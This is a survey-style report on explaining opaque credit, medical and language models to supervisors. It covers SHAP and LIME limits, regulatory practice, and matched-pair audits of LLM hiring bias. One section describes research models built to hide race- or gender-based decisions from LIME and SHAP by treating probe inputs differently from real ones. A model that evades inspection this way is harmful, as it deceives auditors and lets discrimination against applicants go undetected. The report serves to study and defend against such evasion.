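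*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the reference-group effect on artificial data with two population groups. Changing the reference data from one group to the whole dataset moved almost the entire contribution from one feature to the other.

### Models built to pass inspection

The best-known experiment on deception is by Slack and colleagues, who tested whether a dishonest company could hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. They used records on 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they started with a model that decided purely on race or, for the loans, on gender. They then built a disguised version meant to make the same decisions on real records while producing harmless-looking explanations. This was possible because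 LIME and SHAP explain a model largely from its output on artificial records, and a model can treat those differently from real ones.

LIME failed almost completely. In the simplest version of the test, it ranked a harmless feature as the most important for every defendant and every community in the held-out data, and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP missed race as the top feature for every community and 84% of the defendants, and missed gender as the top feature for 85% of the loan applicants. It did somewhat better in a harder version with two harmless features, where it did not rank race first for 67% of defendants and 71% of communities.

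The models built to mislead LIME reproduced the discriminatory decisions perfectly, but those built to mislead SHAP did so for only 75% of communities, 80% of loan applicants and 91% of defendants. Slack and colleagues built the deception on purpose, so their figures don't measure how many companies do anything similar. The experiment does show supervisors that a model can use almost nothing but race even when race has a small bar in the explanation chart.

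These results are now seven years old, and researchers have since worked on both attack and defence. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a way to foil this kind of attack and uses the COMPAS results for comparison. Günther and colleagues (2026), in their paper on explanation cards, cite Hwang and co-authors (2025) as further evidence that an adversary can manipulate SHAP. That work concerns how features are represented, such as whether age enters the model as a number or as a band.

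### Honest methods that contradict each other

Explanations of the same decision can conflict even when the lender is honest. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used post hoc explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one method indicated that a bankruptcy favoured refusal and another indicated that it weighed against refusal.

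Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' complaints into measures. The simplest compares the k most important features in two explanations:

agreement = number of features on both lists / k

If LIME and SHAP share three of their top five features, agreement is 0.6. Other measures also consider the order of the features and whether each one raises or lowers the score. The team applied these measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across different types of model and data. They then showed 24 data scientists conflicting pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

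These are small groups of volunteers, and the percentages would probably shift with another sample. But a larger sample would not remove the disagreement, because LIME and SHAP measure different things and can disagree without either result being wrong. LIME estimates how the score changes when the applicant's data change slightly, while SHAP compares her with a reference group. If the score barely changes with income near her own salary, LIME gives income a weight close to zero. If she earns far less than the reference group, SHAP may still give income the longest bar on the chart.

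*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train the model. This may spare a lender questions about conflicting explanations, but agreement that the developer trained for is weaker evidence than agreement reached independently.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the explanation to be right, from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a bug in her own model is in a cooperative setting. A bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer who may sue is in an adversarial one, because an explanation that exposes a flaw would help the customer. They argue that the bank has so many defensible options that it can pick a convenient explanation without falsifying one.

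Tests on public datasets produced different explanations for the same prediction. For one person and one income-prediction model, SHAP attributed a large contribution to the first of 12 features, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth feature highest. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of black-box model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. A bank could truthfully tell one applicant to reduce the loan and another to find a guarantor.

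The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision. On breast cancer data, the SHAP charts of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. These examples use small datasets and often concern a single person, so they show that such results can occur but not how often.

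Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to run the model on inputs she chooses. She can then test the model for discrimination directly, using data and methods that the bank did not select. Even with full access to the code, she can confirm that the bank ran SHAP properly but cannot show that another reference group would have been more correct.

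A post hoc explanation is stronger evidence when it counts against the lender that supplied it. If a lender hands over a chart showing postcode as the most influential factor, the examiner has a lead worth following, because the lender had no reason to invent that result. A harmless chart from the same lender deserves much less weight, because the lender has an incentive to produce one.

The paper also claims that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. This is true of how much of a refusal is due to debt, which has no unique answer when features interact. But anyone with the model and this applicant's data can check whether she would have passed with $1,000 less debt by rerunning the case. The law calls for both kinds of answer. A counterfactual can meet a request for how different data would have changed the result, while identifying the "main elements"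 of a decision under Article 86 requires a ranking that depends on convention.

### How much one explanation reveals about the rest of the model

Much of this evidence came from particular attacks and datasets, so a developer could reply that a better method would solve the problem. Günther and colleagues (2025) tried to rule that out with a mathematical argument. They start with the explanation "the score is 20 because the model computed 20". It is perfectly faithful to the model, but the applicant learns nothing from it. They therefore ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model might be.

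Suppose a supervisor knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. She learns one applicant's score and strikes out every tree that would have given a different one. Then she receives the SHAP chart and also strikes out every tree that would have produced a different chart. The explanation is informative, in the paper's sense, if the second set of trees is less complex than the first. The measure is Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a family F of models can match labels assigned by coin tosses:

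R(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, xᵢ is a randomly drawn person, n is the number of people, and E is the average over all draws. (The paper uses a supremum, a technical version of the maximum.) If a family can match any set of random labels, knowing that the lender's model belongs to it doesn't help predict how the lender treats anyone else.

For trees of unlimited depth, the SHAP chart does not reduce the complexity at all. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who match her exactly on at least one feature. A deep enough tree can put every other person in a sample into their own tiny compartment and give each of them any score without changing those values. Two lenders could therefore give her the same score and the same chart but make opposite decisions about everyone else in the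 sample. If the supervisor knows that the tree's depth is limited, the chart becomes informative, provided the sample is large enough.

Counterfactuals follow a similar pattern. They are uninformative if the supervisor knows only that the model's output varies smoothly, but informative if she also knows a limit on how fast it can change. The paper proves that explanations based on the model's local slope are also uninformative in the first case. It says many of its negative results are likely to carry over to methods derived from that slope, and it counts LIME among those methods.

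The theorems have practical limits. The negative result for SHAP concerns trees, and the paper contains no separate proof for neural networks. The result also assumes that features vary continuously, so that two people almost never share an exact value, but credit files contain many categories, such as housing status. The most important limit is that the theorems concern what someone can infer about other cases. An applicant who receives a correct counterfactual still learns something true about her own case. But a supervisor's job is to draw inferences about other cases, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that such explanations in their current form would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act. That is a legal opinion from computer scientists, and no court has ruled on the point.

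### Explanation cards

The same research group offered a remedy in 2026. The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues add a statement of where an explanation holds and instructions on how to read it. Their first example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account, and is refused a loan. The bank tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She expects to save $5,000 a year from a higher salary and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes three things that the bank never told her:

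- Monotonicity: a balance above $14,000 is also enough. In symbols, adding any amount to the balance keeps the score f at or above the cut-off t.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice still works if her other data change a little, for instance because she is two years older. Formally, f(x) ≥ t for every x in a box around the suggested point.
- Stability around the input: the same advice works for similar applicants. Everyone in a box around her current data is refused now and would pass after making the same change.

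All three can fail in a complicated model. A random forest may accept a balance of $14,000 but refuse one of $15,000, or accept the same balance at 32 but refuse it at 34. The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative in the earlier sense if it has either kind of stability, and uninformative if it has neither, even if it is monotone.

One sample explanation card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as her savings stay above that amount and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also states that similar applicants under 26.5 are refused for the same reason and get the same advice. A supervisor can check each of these statements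 by running data through the model, because each one covers a defined set of people.

SHAP needs a more complicated card. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. SHAP gives age a contribution of −0.22, and a chart of many patients shows this contribution rising with age. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the patient's age, even though a doctor would naturally conclude from the chart that the model predicts a higher risk for older patients. The contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age, and the chart for age leaves them out. The card therefore compares the SHAP chart with the model's predictions when it is rerun at different ages for 50 similar patients. If the two differ widely, the doctor can see that the chart doesn't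 show how the prediction changes with age.

The cards address the mathematical objection better than the adversarial one, because the lender still picks the counterfactual and writes the card. The region of stability may also be so small that the advice is worthless, although the card would at least show this. No one has yet tested whether applicants or doctors read the cards correctly, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

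### A ranking against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) judged SHAP more favourably in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, brevity and resistance to manipulation. A legal expert among them decided which properties each provision of the Act requires, and a formula combined the ratings and requirements into a score between 0 and 1. SHAP came first for every provision, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 on information for deployers and human oversight, and 0.76 for the technical documentation under Article 11.

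The method behind these figures is less rigorous than their two decimal places suggest. ChatGPT drafted the property scores, and the authors then revised each one based on the literature. They state that the results do not prove legal compliance. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not test whether it also holds when the property scores change.

SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, although Slack and colleagues pushed race or gender out of first place in its explanations in at least two-thirds of cases. If SHAP scored 1, as LIME does, its total for Article 86 would fall from 0.80 to 0.73 and it would still rank first. SHAP also gets a 5 for not leaving out relevant features. Lowering that score to 3 brings the total to 0.67, just behind Anchors, a method that explains decisions with if-then rules. The ranking is useful to a company that has already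 decided to use a post hoc method and wants to compare the trade-offs, but it leaves out models that people can understand without one.

### What models understandable by design cost in accuracy

With the simple models that Rudin recommends, the lender can disclose the model itself, and nobody has to choose among explanations of it.

An additive model, for example, calculates the score as g₁(income) + g₂(debt), where each part is a curve that a person can inspect on a graph. The puzzling 15 points from the worked example disappear in such a model because the effect of income never depends on debt. SHAP then recovers each curve exactly, apart from a constant. Günther and colleagues (2025) warn, however, that if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, a single applicant's SHAP values are still uninformative. The benefit comes from seeing the whole model, so a lender that keeps its additive model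 secret and provides SHAP charts loses most of that benefit.

There is some evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones on the kind of data that lenders use. Rudin's re-arrest rules are one example. In tests by Bordt and colleagues, linear regression also matched a random forest on the diabetes data and had a similarly low error on the breast cancer data. These are a few small datasets, so they cannot prove that a bank with millions of records would lose no accuracy by using a simpler model. Many developers assume that simpler models are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues, for example, attribute the interest in post hoc methods to the higher accuracy of complex models.

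The lender can train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them on cases not used to train either one, so a supervisor does not need a general answer. The comparison should include more than average accuracy. Two models that agree on 94% of predictions give different predictions for six people in a hundred, and a supervisor would want to know who those people are.

A readable model can also be unfair. Slack and colleagues cite earlier legal scholarship showing that discrimination can be hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because a permitted feature may be correlated with a protected one. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this with a hostile provider.

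### What a supervisor can infer from a SHAP chart

The supervisor first has to establish that the chart was produced for the decision in question. She needs the right version of the model, the recorded inputs and the reference group, and she should be able to reproduce the numbers. She can check in seconds whether the bars add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference group's average. If they don't, the chart is wrong or only a rough estimate, but a misleading chart can also pass this test.

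If the chart is genuine and the calculation exact, a bar of any length proves that the model's output depends on that feature for at least some inputs. A missing bar doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a feature lowers the score by 10 points when it enters first and raises it by 10 when it enters second. Its contribution is ½(−10) + ½(10) = 0, so it has no bar, although the model uses it heavily.

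| Claim by the lender | Does a genuine SHAP chart support it? | What to test independently |
|---|---|---|
| "The model uses debt." | Yes, if debt has a bar | Whether it matters for realistic applicants: change debt alone and rerun the model |
| "Debt was the main reason." | Only relative to the chosen reference group | Repeat the calculation with other plausible groups |
| "She would have passed with less debt." | No | Rerun her application with the lower figure |
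| "Other applicants are treated the same way." | No, unless the lender proves that the model is simple or the explanation stable | Run a sample of similar applicants |
| "The model does not discriminate." | No | Compare outcomes across groups, and vary the protected feature and its likely proxies |

A regulator could settle the choice of reference group by rule. American credit law already comes close. The commentary on Regulation B describes a method that measures an applicant's shortfall against applicants who narrowly passed, so the reference group is described in advance. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, this shortfall is the SHAP value with the sign reversed. The method is optional, so American lenders keep some freedom. A rule that named one group for each type of decision would still involve a convention, but lenders could no longer change the group after seeing which reason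 it produced.

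## How do financial and medical supervisors approve systems they cannot fully explain?

Banks and hospitals already rely on models that nobody can fully explain, and their supervisors have working rules for when that is acceptable. The rules mainly require evidence that a model performs well and limits on the harm it can do if it stops doing so. A good explanation helps, but a firm can often make up for a poor one.

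The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. Bank supervisors rarely approve individual models and instead examine how carefully each bank approves its own. The main exception is a model that a bank uses to calculate its minimum capital, which needs the supervisor's permission.

### A bank's review of its own lending model

Bank supervisors call this process model risk management. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has rewritten its expectations for banks and insurers in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which covers AI explicitly and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The current US text is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that older writing on the subject cites.

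Suppose the lender in the earlier examples is a bank that wants to put its neural network through such a review. The bank first enters the network in an inventory. OSFI expects the entry to include the network's version, the date it went into use, its data sources, its approved uses, its known limitations and the date of its next review.

The bank then rates the risk. A network that decides every loan application would probably get a high rating, because it is complex and a large part of the bank's business depends on it. Under OSFI's guideline, a higher rating means more frequent reviews, closer monitoring and approval by someone more senior.

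Next, people who did not build the network validate it. The Federal Reserve calls their work "effective challenge" and wants them to have the expertise to criticise the model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. With a scorecard, a validator can read the formula and check whether each factor moves the score in a sensible direction. She cannot do that with a neural network, but she can run a simpler model on the same applications and investigate the cases where the two disagree.

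Outcome testing compares the network's predictions with what borrowers later did. Suppose it predicted that 4% of 5,000 borrowers would default within a year, which is 200 people. If defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation is

√(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 14

so 290 defaults would be more than six standard deviations above the prediction. The validator would know that something was wrong without knowing what. (Defaults cluster in a recession, so in practice she would allow a wider margin.) The test also has a blind spot, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the network wrongly rejects a whole group of good borrowers, the default figures can look excellent.

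After approval, the bank monitors changes in the applicants, the data and the network's error rate. OSFI wants thresholds set in advance that trigger a new review, and it lists frequent overrides by staff among the reasons to retire a model. The bank can also limit the network's use, for example by restricting it to small loans or by sending applications with scores near the cut-off to a loan officer.

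### What can stand in for an explanation

In its guideline, OSFI tells banks to consider how explainable a model needs to be and whether a "black box" calls for alternative controls. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating measures, such as extra capital, more cautious settings or a contingency plan, or if the people involved with the model justify using it anyway. The second option is the weaker safeguard because those people include the developers and users who want the model approved.

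The US agencies suggest that validating some models with "interpretability measures" or by comparison with other models may be more practical than assessing their underlying theory. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is finished, provided it considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

The US guidance is also much weaker than its predecessor's reputation might suggest. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance does not cover generative AI, including large language models, or AI agents. The agencies leave the controls for these systems to each bank's own risk management. According to KPMG's summary, *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency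 Guidance*, the agencies plan to ask the industry for information about such models.

The Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, makes the most developed case for substitutes. In its paper *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out that under the usual rules, complexity raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating raises the demand for explanation, so the demand is strongest for the models that are hardest to explain. They also review the weaknesses of SHAP and LIME and doubt that one method is enough for a complex model.

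One proposal is an explainability waiver, which would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if the model clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the bank might have to test often whether the outputs remain stable, monitor them continuously, strengthen human oversight and install a circuit breaker that stops the model automatically in extreme conditions. The proposal reflects its authors' personal views and does not bind any supervisor.

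For models that set a bank's capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the international banking standard, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives:

risk-weighted assets = max(result from the bank's models, 0.725 × result from the standard method)

If the standard method gives $1,000 million and the bank's models give $600 million, the bank has to use $725 million. With a hypothetical floor of 90%, it would have to use $900 million. The supervisor therefore doesn't need to understand the model to limit how much capital the bank saves through an error in it. But the floor protects only the bank's solvency, not an applicant whom the same model wrongly refuses.

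The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members supervise stock markets and investment firms, published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* on 25 May 2026. The toolkit is non-binding and covers every type of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). Under the toolkit, according to a law firm's bulletin on Mondaq, supervisors can judge risk by how complex the system is, how closely people oversee it, and how much harm it could do to clients and markets. Oversight ranges from a person who is free to ignore the system's advice to no human involvement.

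IOSCO acknowledges that generative AI may be hard to understand, explain and test, and points supervisors to guardrails, human oversight and disclosure as ways to reduce the risk of false outputs. It also warns that overseers may trust the system too much, which is a serious problem for any rule that accepts human oversight in place of an explanation. A loan officer who cannot tell why the network gave an applicant a score of 0.43 has little basis for overruling it unless she has other evidence about the applicant.

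The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, took a similar position in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the draft, firms would adopt more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or consider compensating controls.

Some supervisors reject such a trade. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not treat a supplier's model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Applied strictly, this rule would prohibit much current practice. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents only partially understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

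### How the FDA authorises an AI device

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, many of them for reading medical images. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. All three routes require the manufacturer to describe its software, but none generally requires an explanation of each output.

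The FDA relied on performance evidence when it authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018. The system examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and decides, without a specialist, whether to refer the patient. Its trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff et al., 2018). Expert graders who did not see the system's results provided the reference diagnosis. The investigators had decided in advance that the system must catch at least 85% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of those without it (its specificity). It caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

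The FDA also restricted who could be screened. It told doctors not to use the system on patients with persistent vision loss, for example, or previous laser treatment or surgery on the eye. A bank does much the same when it confines a model to small loans. Both restrictions keep the system to cases like those it was tested on.

In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten non-binding principles of good machine learning practice. The agencies ask developers to use data that represent the intended patients, keep test data separate from training data, test under clinically relevant conditions and monitor the device after release. One principle concerns the combined performance of the doctor and the AI, including whether people can interpret the output. In 2024, the agencies added non-binding principles on transparency, under which manufacturers should tell users about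 a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations, but describe its logic only "when available".

American law gives explanations a bigger role in regulating some software that advises doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, this software is not a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Where it applies, an explanation can replace FDA review, which an opaque product must still go through. This is reasonable if the software applies a published guideline that the doctor can look up, but much riskier if the stated basis is a post hoc explanation that might not match what the model did.

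### The case for validation over explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that regulators should not require explanations of individual medical decisions. One of their main examples is the heat map, an image that highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. A bright patch over the lung shows the doctor which area mattered, but not whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or an irrelevant mark there. The doctor has to guess, and she is likely to assume that the model relied on what she would have looked for herself.

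"The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care", a 2021 paper in The Lancet Digital Health, concludes that thorough validation, including tests at hospitals that did not supply the training data, protects patients more directly than explanations of individual decisions. It still supports using explanation methods to help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases.

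An experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) gives some support to the worry about false reassurance. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The task was very different from medical work, and the participants were not professionals. But the model was transparent, so an unfaithful explanation can't account for the result.

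### What an average can hide

The main reply to Ghassemi and her co-authors is that validation usually produces an average, and an average can look good while the model fails a particular group. Suppose a test includes 1,000 patients with a disease. The model detects it in 92% of the 900 patients in group A but in only 60% of the 100 in group B. Its overall sensitivity is

(828 + 60) / 1,000 = 88.8%

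which would beat the 85% target in the IDx-DR trial.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from one of the same researchers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and only 0.77 for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

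Performance can also fall when a model moves to a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a pneumonia model on X-rays from two sources. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those sources and 0.82 on images from a third. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning system from the hospital software supplier Epic on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The system missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

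Validation exposed all three failures, so Ghassemi and her co-authors could argue that the remedy is better validation, with separate results for each group and each site. This is mostly right, but someone first has to think of which groups to compare. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but Oakden-Rayner had to label the chest drains by looking at the images. An explanation that highlighted the drain would not have proved the fault, but it could have prompted an examiner to compare results for patients with and without one.

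The IDx-DR trial was also too small to show that the system works equally well for small groups of patients. About 200 people in the trial had the disease, so a group that made up a tenth of them would contain about 20 patients. A sensitivity of 87% measured on 20 patients has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The missing evidence has to come from monitoring after authorisation.

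### Are opaque models like drugs with unknown mechanisms?

Defenders of opaque medical AI often point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors used aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. US law requires manufacturers to show in well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but not to know how it works.

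The history of medicine also gives reason to distrust a plausible mechanism. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. But Echt and colleagues (1991) reported a randomised trial in which 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Doctors had relied on a clear and partly correct explanation without a trial, and patients died as a result.

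Knowing how a drug works can still reveal which patients an average result doesn't describe. Clopidogrel prevents blood clots only after the liver converts it into an active form, and some people inherit a version of the responsible enzyme that barely does this. Once researchers understood the conversion, they knew which patients to study, and in 2010 the FDA added a prominent warning that the drug may be less effective for people with that version of the enzyme.

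The comparison with drugs is weak mainly because the evidence for AI devices is usually poorer. A new drug normally goes through randomised trials that measure what happens to patients. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, often based on their accuracy on stored images. Even the IDx-DR trial, which recruited new patients, measured whether the system agreed with experts, not whether fewer people lost their sight. A drug's molecule is also the same in every hospital, whereas a model may receive images from a different scanner or get a software update. Aspirin is therefore a good precedent for authorising an opaque model that has passed trials of comparable quality, but a weak one for authorising a model that has only done well on its developer's own data.

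### Barclays researchers look inside language models

Language models are harder to validate than models that score credit or analyse eye scans. They handle many tasks, often with no single right answer to check against, and can produce different outputs from the same prompt. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater, two researchers at Barclays, propose that banks use mechanistic interpretability to understand and monitor them. They test it on financial tasks, including judging whether a text is positive or negative about a company, and on detecting bias and made-up statements. Their methods measure a model's activations and can also change them to alter its behaviour.

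Model-risk reviewers could use such methods for both validation and monitoring. Suppose a bank uses a model to rate news articles, and the bank's validators find a pattern of activations that tracks bad financial news. They could record the pattern's strength for every article and raise an alarm if it began to respond to a company's nationality instead. An outcome test might take months to reveal the same change, or might never reveal it if the errors cancelled out.

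The bank would need white-box access, which it has if the model's weights are public but usually lacks if it rents the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that financial firms generally cannot afford to build their own large language models, and that suppliers may be reluctant to explain how theirs work. The validators would also need evidence for their label, as with the postcode pattern in the loan example.

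No financial or medical supervisor appears to have publicly based a decision on evidence of this kind. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss attribution graphs, a method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to trace part of the path from a prompt to an answer. They present the method as a glimpse into one model and leave it out of the safeguards they recommend. The US agencies' guidance does not cover the language models that the Barclays researchers want to examine, although it refers to "interpretability measures", which might include such evidence.

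## What can behavioural tests and a model's written reasoning show?

A supervisor who cannot see inside a model can still experiment on it. Economists have experimented on human recruiters in a similar way for decades. In a matched-pair audit, also called a correspondence audit, they send employers pairs of invented applications that differ in only one attribute, usually a name associated with a racial group, and compare the replies. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls such audits the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination.

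### How a matched-pair audit works

In the loan example, an investigator can test the effect of postcode by running 1,000 applications twice, here with a postcode from district A and then with one from district B. Suppose she gets these results:

| | Accepted with B | Refused with B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with A | 600 | 40 |
| Refused with A | 15 | 345 |

In 945 pairs, the postcode made no difference. In the other 55 it changed the decision, 40 times in favour of A and 15 times in favour of B. With b = 40, c = 15 and n = 1,000 pairs, the gap in acceptance rates is

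gap = (b − c) / n = 25 / 1,000 = 2.5 percentage points

Another sample of applications would give a slightly different gap. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.74 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 1.1 to 3.9 points. McNemar's test then checks whether chance could have split the 55 changed decisions so unevenly:

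χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 24² / 55 ≈ 10.5

If the network favoured neither district, a value this high would turn up in only about one audit in 800.

The investigator can draw her conclusion without knowing the network's weights or activations. Both applications went through the same version of the network and differed only in the postcode, so the postcode must have changed the decision. This assumes that the network gives the same answer when it receives the same application twice. Language models often don't, because they choose their words partly at random, so an auditor has to switch off that randomness or repeat each run many times.

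### Fourteen language models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran an audit of this kind on fourteen language models. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed each model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

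The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, returned a yes for only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named one in 443. That is a gap of 510 in 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43. The four pairs for each job are not independent, so the interval comes from resampling whole advertisements. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

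None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. In a comparison of men with women, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models after the initial training on text reversed the bias. The timing fits this explanation, but the audit cannot test it, because it shows only that a name changes the decision, not what in the model or its training is responsible.

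Even when the gap is near zero, the name can affect individual answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Every later model, including the four with no significant gap, changed its answer in at least 547 pairs (more than 2%). Some of these changes may reflect a particular name rather than the group it suggests, but an applicant could still miss an interview because of them.

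Auditors also use measures that are easy to confuse. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of résumé search by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) in which White-associated names did better in 85% of comparisons. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2.12 points, because a group can win most comparisons by tiny margins. The same paper describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time even when the bias was moderate, so an employer should not count on a human reviewer to correct a biased model.

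### What the pairs leave out

Because the two applications agree on everything except the name, the audit cannot detect discrimination that works through the matched details. If a model marks down applicants from certain schools, and those schools have mostly Black students, both applicants in the pair are marked down equally and the gap between them is zero. The audit would also miss discrimination based on a postcode that the network infers from other matched data. An auditor therefore also has to compare real outcomes across groups.

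The result is also specific to the set-up that produced it. Gao and colleagues used a short standard instruction and a one-word answer, but an employer's software may add its own criteria, rank the candidates or combine several models. According to their paper, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated by race, sex and age. The audit of fourteen general models gives that court very little evidence about Workday's product. The plaintiffs would need to run pairs through the version of the product that rejected them.

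The model version matters because the result can change quickly between releases. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in a 2023 model to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in a 2024 model, and a 2026 model had no significant gap. An employer therefore can't assume that a newer model has the same bias, or even a bias in the same direction. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* notes that building dozens of matched résumés for each type of job, and repeating the work after every retraining, is too slow for the pace at which companies release models. It proposes generating the pairs and calculating the fairness measures automatically.

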